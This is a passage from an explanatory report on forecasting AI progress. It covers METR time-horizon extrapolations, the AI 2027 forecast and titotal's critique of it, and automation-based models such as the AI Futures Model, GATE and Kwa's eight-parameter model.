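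Estimates of how long tasks take humans can greatly affect the measured trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose completion times engineers had estimated, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for systems from 2024. They suggest that the estimates were too low for the easy problems, which would make the gap between short and long tasks look larger and add doublings.

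On November 20, 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

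### From a horizon to a date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours. Suppose the milestone requires 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That is about 167 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167). Counting from the model's release, this takes about 30 months at four months per doubling, ending in summer 2028, or about 52 months at seven months per doubling, ending in spring 2030.

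The next table varies the required horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, uses the first three lengths for a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. The last length is ten workyears.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait at 3 months each | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.7 | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
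| 167 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 22 months | 30 months | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours | 10.7 | 32 months | 43 months | 75 months |

Raising the requirement tenfold always adds 3.3 doublings, which is 10 months at the fastest rate in the table and 23 at the slowest.

The starting point is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in about September 2027 starting from the top of that interval, or December 2028 starting from the bottom. The interval is wide because the model succeeds on nearly every task in the suite, and because METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

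By May 2026 METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes every system above that limit from its trend fit. Some forecasters get around the limit by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index into a horizon, at about five index points per doubling of the 80% horizon. That conversion is based on systems that METR could measure, so applying it to stronger ones is another extrapolation.

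The uncertainty bands in published extrapolations often leave out some sources of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, computes its bands by redrawing the set of AI systems 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The bands show how much the date depends on which systems are in the sample. They do not include uncertainty about the tasks or about whether the line stays straight.

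### Which horizon is long enough?

No measurement shows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. In the April 2025 forecast published with *AI 2027*, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland started from the same data, but Jurkovic required an 80% horizon of a month and a half for a superhuman coder, and Lifland required ten years. Lifland set his requirement higher to allow for the limits of METR's tasks. The two lengths are about 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months at the forecast's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling.

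The horizon a milestone requires depends on the success rate it requires. A company that wants 80% reliability needs a 50% horizon about five times as long as one that accepts 50%, which takes 2.3 more doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses the gap as a delay of two doublings, or 14 months at the original rate, between AI doing a task half the time and doing it 80% of the time. METR has not measured horizons at 99%, which would take many more very short tasks, so its data don't cover milestones that demand near-perfect work.

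A forecaster also has to decide how much METR's tidy, self-contained tasks differ from a programmer's job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that at 80% success, the METR-style horizons implied by index scores are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would add five doublings to the forecast, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, so no fixed adjustment to the threshold would be enough.

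Speed and cost also matter, because METR ignores how long the AI takes. An AI could complete year-long projects and still be too slow or too expensive to count as a superhuman coder.

### Which curve?

The worked example uses a constant doubling time of four months, so the 7.4 doublings to 2,000 hours take about 30 months. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about 22 months. If each took 10% more, they would take about 41. For a requirement of 20,000 hours, the wait is 27 months with shrinking doubling times, 43 with constant ones and 71 with growing ones.

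METR's published fits support a constant doubling time. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a later ceiling.

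Some evidence suggests the trend is bending upward. o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the trend line since 2019 fits slightly less well with the new tasks than it did before. The doubling time is also shorter in each later window. A steadily accelerating curve would produce this pattern, but so would a single switch from one exponential to a faster one around 2024.

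Epoch AI looked for a similar break elsewhere and found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML, a test that gives the AI no external tools and that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of earlier data for that test. The pattern fits the one-time gain from reinforcement learning that Nostalgebraist suspected at least as well as continuing acceleration.

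If growth in reinforcement learning spending caused the recent speedup, progress may slow again. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a company can increase reinforcement learning spending tenfold without raising its total spending much. Once the share is large, this spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The same analysis still gives a median of three years to AGI, so a forecast can include a slowdown and still predict an early date.

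The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees of temperature do, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by stating the milestone as a time horizon, since the start and finish are then in the same units. But assuming that each doubling takes equally long still relies on the doublings being about equally hard.

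Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, using a flexible curve common to all the systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicts results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

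This affects the trend line since 2023, which begins with GPT-4 at about four minutes. Of the 6.5 doublings from there to Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over five hours, about three fell in the range of task lengths where extra length added little difficulty. Some of the growth in that period was therefore easier to achieve, and an extrapolation uses it to predict doublings that may be harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

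### The April 2025 forecast behind AI 2027

The best-known use of METR's trend is Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the superhuman coder, which they calculated in two ways.

The time-horizon-extension method started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Its central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster set a required horizon, and the simulation calculated how long the trend would take to reach it. It then added some months for the company to make the system cheap and fast enough. Finally, it shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

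The forecasters preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which started from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that each take a person about eight hours. They forecast when AI would reach the top of that benchmark, then estimated how long developers would need to get from that AI to one that can handle real work at the leading company. They also used METR's trend to estimate one of the gaps that the AI would have to close.

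In the first method, Lifland and Jurkovic each gave roughly 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, with doublings that shorten by 10% each time. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take:

*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and later doublings are faster, AI systems reach Jurkovic's time-horizon threshold of a month and a half in about 29 months and Lifland's threshold of ten years in about 37. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months. Accelerating growth shrinks the gap between the two arrival times from 28 months to 8, so the choice of curve had more influence on the forecast than the choice of threshold.

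### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model and its code. The most serious objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity at a finite time and has no meaningful value after it. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the total time can never exceed *T* / 0.1, which is 45 months when *T* is 4.5.

The limit does not depend on the starting or required horizon. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the requirement were a trillion years. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

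A curve with a strange limit can still be a fair approximation over a short period, and titotal accepted that in principle. The complaint was that the forecasters gave no good reason for this particular curve:

- They fixed the 10% reduction at a single value in every simulation, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They also fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, despite METR's wide error bars.
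- They argued that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really is, so this argument pointed the other way. Lifland agreed to remove it.
- They argued that going from a week to a year may be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this for AI, which learns from examples, because examples of short tasks are far more plentiful.
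- They cited the faster growth of 2024 and 2025. It rested on few data points, and many different accelerating curves could account for it.

titotal also accused the write-up of misrepresenting parts of the code. The write-up described the accelerating curve in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal had to work one out. The curve labeled exponential was not METR's fitted trend, since it used a faster doubling time, and it did not stay exponential once the simulation had added the speedup from AI research.

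When titotal ran the model backward, its output matched neither METR's measured horizons nor any plausible history of AI speeding up research. Several quite different curves fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* fully agrees that many trajectories fit the past data. It also acknowledges a bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up research between now and the arrival of the superhuman coder. The bug caused most of the poor match with the past, and fixing it alone moved the median by about nine months.

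The group paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. With all their corrections and a few of the group's own, the time-horizon method's median under Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also conceded problems in how it had combined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It disagreed that the model was bad, and argued that using an imperfect model along with judgment is better than using judgment alone.

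A 27-month shift is large, but Lifland's final forecast already had a median of 2030, so the corrections mattered most to readers who had taken the model's output as the forecast.

The group still defended the accelerating curve, saying it should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than its original 45% and offering two better arguments for it.

Two arguments suggest that later doublings of the time horizon should take less effective compute than earlier ones. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If every doubling took the same amount of effective compute, no finite amount would be enough to get there, so an AI that does get there with a finite amount must have gone through doublings that took less and less. The second is that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and keeping track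 of a project. An AI that can do a thousand-year task probably has most of what a two-thousand-year task needs, whereas a one-minute task and a two-minute task may have little in common.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a task's length. The AI Futures Project defines it as the time people take to do the task, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do everything people can do, within limits on speed and computing cost. If length instead means the number of steps, an infinite horizon seems absurd, because some task will always be too hard for any given AI. METR measures length in human time, which supports the AI Futures Project's definition.

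Even on that reading, the argument shows only that growth must accelerate at some point before AI surpasses people at every length. The acceleration could begin at a horizon of a day or a decade, and the argument doesn't support a reduction of 10% per doubling. Nguyen and Fithian's results do not show the acceleration starting yet. If long tasks were becoming easier relative to their length, difficulty would level off at the long end of METR's suite, but they found that it still rises nearly in step with length beyond 30 minutes. However, METR has few tasks much longer than a day, so the test does not reach the lengths where the group expects the effect.

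Early measurements were mixed. In August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread begun by tdo (2025), noted that the accelerating line on a graph from *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just measured 25 minutes at the same 80% success rate, which the commenter considered strong evidence against the curve. On the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The line was a few months early, which is a modest error for a forecast of that kind and is little evidence about whether later doublings will keep getting shorter.

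The group's claim also concerns effective compute, not calendar time. If companies increase their compute more slowly, the horizon could grow more slowly each year even while each doubling takes less compute. If AI speeds up research into better methods, effective compute grows faster. METR's trend line has no term for that speedup. The April 2025 forecast added one by hand, and that term contained the nine-month bug.

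## How do automation-based models work, and does added complexity help?

METR's trend line assumes that AI research keeps its past pace. Automation-based models calculate how the pace changes once AI does part of the research. At each simulated moment they work out:

- how much of the research AI can do, given its effective compute;
- how much faster the research goes as a result;
- how quickly methods improve at that speed;
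- how much effective compute the better methods and the growing supply of chips provide.

The new level of effective compute then goes back into the first step, and the calculation repeats. Davidson's 2023 model already had this loop, but it covered the whole economy and took its compute requirement from Bio Anchors. Most newer models focus on research inside AI companies and take their requirement from recent capability trends. Their number of inputs ranges from three to more than thirty.

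### What slows the loop down

If nothing slowed it, the loop would accelerate out of control almost immediately. Two effects do slow it, and every model has to include numerical estimates of both.

Tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest. Suppose AI handles half of a project's tasks almost instantly. The human staff can then all work on the other half, so the project goes twice as fast, however good the AI is at its own half. If *f* is the share of tasks that AI does, then:

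speedup = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. It gives a speedup of 2x at 50% automation, 10x at 90% and 100x at 99%, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

The rule assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution. With its default setting, unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks would give a speedup of (1 − *f*)^(−1.5), or 2.8x at 50% automation and 32x at 90%.

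Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists often describe this with a formula from the growth theorist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *S* = research effort × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is software efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each unit of compute, and *β* sets how fast new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to a tenth, unless research effort has grown tenfold in the meantime. Doubling research effort once therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily.

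### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project divides its December 2025 model into three stages. The equations stay the same throughout, but different kinds of work drive progress in each stage.

The first stage covers coding and ends when AI reaches Automated Coder (AC). The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. By default the curve levels off at 105%. A real share cannot exceed 100%, but the higher ceiling lets the curve cross 100% at a finite level of effective compute, and that level is AC.

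In the model, human coders and AI agents together supply coding labor, but they get in each other's way when they work in parallel, so quadrupling the number of coders only about doubles coding speed. Faster coding leads to more experiments, but experiments also need compute, so research can speed up much less than coding does. The forecasters' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labor runs from 2x to about 200x.

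The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies the number of experiments by the taste of whoever picks them. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves as effective compute rises, and AI replaces each human researcher it surpasses. The stage ends at Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when AI matches the best human. The stage's length depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste already is at AC, and how fast that taste improves. With Kokotajlo's inputs, AI reaches the taste of a median company researcher in May 2030, when it speeds up coding about tenfold.

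The third stage is takeoff, in which AI that has fully automated AI research improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

How fast this goes depends largely on whether better taste alone can keep shortening the time that the next improvement takes. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute. If compute and coding add nothing further, the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings of research speed is:

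*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

When *m* is larger than *β*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it nears physical limits. The group's median values are about 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. But the inputs are very uncertain, and successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

AI can still reach superintelligence through growth in compute when taste alone is not enough. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from AC to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly to allow for AI's effect on chips and the economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of AC.

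### How a trend fixes the requirement for AC

The S-shaped curve for coding depends on how much effective compute AC takes, which nobody has observed. Bio Anchors estimated its compute requirement from the human brain. The AI Futures Project extrapolates a measured trend instead, and since August 2026 users have been able to choose among three such trends.

**Time horizon** was the original anchor. The model first converts METR's trend from calendar time to effective compute, which gives the effective compute each doubling of the horizon has needed. The forecaster then picks the horizon that AC requires, and the model extends the trend to that horizon to estimate how much effective compute AC would need.

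**Coding uplift** works differently because the model already calculates it at every level of effective compute. The forecaster enters the present uplift and the time that (uplift − 1) now takes to double. These two numbers set the height and steepness of the automation curve, which determines the point where AI alone can do all coding.

Forecasting from **revenue** requires guessing how much the leading AI company would earn when it reaches AC. The model links revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising about 15 points a year in August 2026. At that pace, revenue would grow tenfold each year, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold.

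Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift because the uplift level that corresponds to AC is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon, although time horizons are easier to measure. Revenue is the least direct indicator because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing capacity a company devotes to customers. The three anchors nevertheless give similar dates for AC.

Forecasts anchored to time horizons are sensitive to whether the doubling time changes. In the discussion under his note for METR, Thomas Kwa gives the group's median requirement as 125 years of human work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 14 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. If every doubling takes four months, reaching that requirement takes 57 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 31 months. If each takes 10% more,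 it takes 117 months.

The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

The same effect is smaller with Kokotajlo's inputs. When he replaced his accelerating curve with a constant one in December 2025 and changed nothing else, the AC date moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the constant curve gave 2030.

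### GATE, the version with the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) adds AI's effects on the economy. In the model, investment pays for more computation to train and run AI, and more capable AI automates more work. The economy then produces more and can invest more in AI.

The first module turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute, and expanding quickly costs extra. The second turns effective compute into a share of automated tasks. Within limits, more computation per task can make up for a smaller training run. In one worked example, 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training. The last module calculates economic output, and the tasks that humans still do limit its growth.

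In the model, an imaginary planner chooses every investment to maximize people's long-run consumption. This makes the model solvable, but it leaves out competition between AI companies, which could make them invest faster or hold back a product.

*GATE* also measures research effort in dollars and does not track how much of the research AI performs. AI can therefore speed up research by making the economy richer, but the model does not represent a company replacing its engineers with AI. At the default setting, doubling the money spent on hardware research raises the growth rate of hardware efficiency by only about 10%.

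The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* puts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median inputs. That date deserves little weight. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says the model still needs calibrating with real-world data, and its *How close is AI to taking my job* counts more than forty parameters. *GATE* is better suited to questions about investment and growth. For example, one result is that the economy could put more than a fifth of its yearly output into AI.

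### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa summarized the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. In February 2026, after about 15 hours of work, he published a simpler model in a note for METR. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons.

Two equations make up the model. One gives the speed at which software efficiency *S* improves:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

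Here *L* is the number of human researchers and engineers, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets *L* / (1 − *f*) of their labor, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much research output rises with labor and with compute. Dividing both sides by *S* gives Jones's formula, in which *β* reflects how ideas get harder to find.

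The other equation gives the share of the work that AI can do:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

*C* × *S* is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work. The exponent *v* sets how quickly further effective compute automates the rest. The share of work AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve toward 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa calls the input values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking people in the field.

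| Input | Value or range | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year | The starting speed |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5x to 67x more effective compute |
| *f* in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | AI multiplies labor by 1.33x to 2x |
| *α* / (*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Labor's share of the effect on research |
| *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 | Doubling labor and compute together raises research output by 1.7x to 2x |
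| *β* | 0.3 to 1 | With research effort constant, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts its growth rate to between a half and a tenth |
| Human labor | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Set in advance |
| Compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then from 2x in 2030 down to 1.25x in 2058 | Set in advance |

The simulations draw the uncertain inputs independently. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development in late 2032, although Kwa's note also gives mid-2032. By 2035, most simulations have software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high.

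The date depends mostly on *β*, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *v*, the speed of automation. Raising *β* to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Slow automation pushes the median past 2035 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, meaning that going from 50% to 73% automation takes at least 37 times as much effective compute. Kwa concludes that the date falls after 2036 only if ideas get harder quickly and automation is slow. Labor's share has a modest effect because both labor and compute are growing fast.

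### How much does the loop matter in Kwa's model?

AI's help with research has a surprisingly small effect on Kwa's date. Raising automation from 37.5% to 99% multiplies the labor on each remaining task by about 62, but because *α* is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, research output rises only about 2.4-fold. In comparison, compute grows roughly a thousandfold over the nine years to 2035, which raises research output more than a hundredfold.

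With every input at the middle of its range, the two equations reach 99% around the start of 2033, close to Kwa's median. Freezing AI's contribution to research at its January 2026 level delays the same capability by only about nine months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on compute growth, the starting speed of software progress and the automation curve.

A commenter on the METR note ran a harsher test by removing all algorithmic progress, both human and AI. The model still predicted 99% automation by 2045 from compute growth alone. The commenter could not say how to judge whether the automation curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that the curve's shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

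This result bears on a long-running objection to fast takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the skeptics' case that experiments need compute and later ideas need more of it, so unlimited AI labor would soon run out of experiments to speed up. Kwa's equation has no such limit because it multiplies labor and compute together (a Cobb-Douglas form), so enough labor can always make up for scarce compute. Kwa says this is the only one of his simplifications that makes his forecast date earlier.

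The commenter replaced this part of the model with one in which labor and compute cannot easily substitute for each other, and the date moved by perhaps two years. That is less than economists who stress such bottlenecks would expect. Kwa had already offered a reason, that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period and stays near its present level in runs that reach 99% around 2034. A member of the AI Futures Project accepted the shortcut as reasonable for Kwa's model but replied that this reasoning does not hold in the project's own model, where AI eventually does all the coding, and labor can grow without limit.

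The bottleneck objection therefore matters much more for what happens after AC than for when AC arrives, and Kwa's shortcut is unsuitable for a model of takeoff.

### The three-parameter uplift model

The simplest model drops the research equation and extrapolates coding uplift. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), uplift rises from 2x to the 20x required for AC in 21 months, reaching it in May 2028.

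Lifland and colleagues explain that the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which put coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. This means (uplift − 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

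The staff probably overestimate their own speedup, but a constant bias affects the doubling time less than it affects the present level. The required 20x is below the full model's 32x because, in practice, people can use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than they do.

The three-parameter model is closely related to Kwa's. If uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), then (uplift − 1) equals *f* / (1 − *f*), and his S-shaped curve makes that equal to:

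uplift − 1 = (effective compute / *E*)^*v*

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant interval, so Kwa's model reduces to the three-parameter model.

Kwa starts with software improving 5x a year and compute growing 2.6x a year, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At that rate, (uplift − 1) doubles every 4.9 months if 1/*v* is 1.5, every 9 months if 1/*v* is in the middle of his range, and every 14 months if it is 4.2. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is at the fast end. Some of the difference is reasonable, because Kokotajlo's figure covers only coding, while Kwa's covers all AI research and development, parts of which are probably harder to automate.

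The steady doubling time is a simplification, but it has little effect on this forecast. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AC would arrive after 18 months instead of 21, and if each took 10% more, after 25. In the time-horizon calculation, the same two assumptions give 31 and 117 months. The uplift forecast is much less sensitive to an unknown trend in doubling times because it needs only about four doublings, while the time-horizon forecast needs fourteen.

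### Why Kwa's date and the AC date differ

The May 2028 and late 2032 dates are for different milestones, so the gap of more than four years between them doesn't directly measure disagreement. AC covers only coding and corresponds to an uplift of 20x in the three-parameter model. Kwa's milestone covers 99% of all AI research and development, including choosing experiments, and corresponds to an uplift of 100x.

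Under Amdahl's law, a 20x uplift means 95% automation. Going from there to 99% takes another 2.4 doublings of (uplift − 1), which is 12 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time and about 22 months at the middle of Kwa's range. Even with all of Kokotajlo's inputs, applied to the whole of AI research, 99% automation would not arrive until about May 2029.

The rest of the gap comes from the inputs, mainly the doubling time. Kwa's date is best read as somewhere around SAR, since AI that does 99% of the work must already make most of the research decisions. His curve never reaches 100%, so it has no point at which a company could do without human researchers.

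### What does each simplification lose?

| Model | Inputs | Milestone | Central date | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift extrapolation, Lifland and colleagues | 3 | AC | May 2028, with Kokotajlo's inputs | Any change in the pace of research or the supply of compute |
| Kwa's model, METR | 8 | 99% of AI research and development | 2032 | Research taste as a separate skill; full automation; takeoff |
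| AI Futures Model, AI Futures Project | 33 | AC, SAR, superintelligence and others | Late 2030 for AC, with Lifland's inputs | AI's effect on chips and the economy; shortages of data |
| *GATE* | Over 40 | Full automation | 2034, with median inputs | Competition between companies; shortages of data; who does the research |

The three-parameter model is safest over short periods because it can't represent a slowdown in compute growth, such as the one Kwa assumes after 2029. This hardly matters if AC arrives in 2028, but with a doubling time of 14 months the same calculation puts AC in 2031, when compute growth may have slowed.

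Kwa's model can represent that slowdown. It treats research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already involves, which is acceptable while humans still make the main decisions. After SAR, taste far better than any human's might make research many times more productive, and Kwa says takeoff could then be faster than his model suggests. He presents it only as a model of when AC or SAR arrives.

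Only the AI Futures Model represents each step from AC to superintelligence, and some of its detail has clearly improved it. The group compared its December 2025 model with the time-horizon method it had used for *AI 2027*, using Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating horizon in both. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the five years to these changes:

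- about two years to a smaller speedup from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model had no allowance for ideas getting harder to find;
- about one year to counting the compute that experiments need;
- about one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff;
- about one year to new estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

The first two changes, which moved the forecast by about three years, corrected the structure of the model. Kwa's eight-parameter version also includes them, with terms for ideas getting harder to find and for compute. Adding a missing cause that clearly has an effect can improve a forecast without requiring 33 parameters.

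Adding a parameter to a model helps less when nobody can measure it. The doubling difficulty growth factor, for example, has to be estimated by judgment, and a 21-year range for AC mostly reflects uncertainty about this factor. Kwa left it out and got a much narrower range of dates.

A narrower range is an improvement only if the uncertainty has actually fallen. In the discussion under the note for METR, a member of the AI Futures Project called Kwa's model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own view was more uncertain than the model's output. His simulations vary the inputs but always assume the same S-shaped curve, so the results leave out the chance that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the curve implies.

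Kwa gave a reason to think the very late dates are unlikely. He assumed that AI did at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.6x. Automation that rises this steeply would reach 95% at a time horizon of about 14 years, far short of 125 years, and would put the milestone before about 2045. The group replied that there is too little evidence about current uplift, or its trend, to support the calculation. It also said that the 1.6x figure on its own website should have been 1.8x, which would make the rise steeper.

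Both sides agreed that uplift could plausibly become a better basis than time horizons by the end of 2026 if the data improved. Lifland and colleagues made uplift their preferred anchor in August, but the estimates they cited of its current level still ranged from 1.04x, in a METR experiment that METR thinks is biased downward, to 4x, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

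## Do the measurements behind the models reflect real work?

Errors in the quantity a timeline model extrapolates carry over into its forecast. Suppose AI systems complete eight-hour tasks on METR's suite but only one-hour tasks in a real company. A forecaster who uses the eight-hour figure for real work starts three doublings too far along. If task length doubles every four months, the forecast date is a year too early. If the gap is also growing, the forecaster has the wrong growth rate as well, and the error increases with every year of extrapolation.

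The newest models extrapolate time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uplift or revenue, none of which directly measures how well AI does AI research.

### Noise at the top of the time-horizon scale

To estimate a time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the AI completes and some that it fails. The longest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few of them to set an upper limit. That is why the interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

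Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's Joel Becker thought adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Those figures are 1.3 doublings apart, so one task could shift a forecast by about five months. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee writes that the interval is too wide to tell whether this jump was real, though many people took it as a sign of acceleration.

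Most benchmarks fail more visibly than time horizons as AI improves. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. A time horizon has no maximum, so when models can complete nearly all the test tasks, the estimate can keep rising while its uncertainty interval widens.

More long tasks would narrow the uncertainty. METR reports that when it doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour for human testers, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

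The choice of success rate also matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's original time horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio is almost 11, compared with the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier systems. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as older models'.

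### The work that METR's tasks leave out

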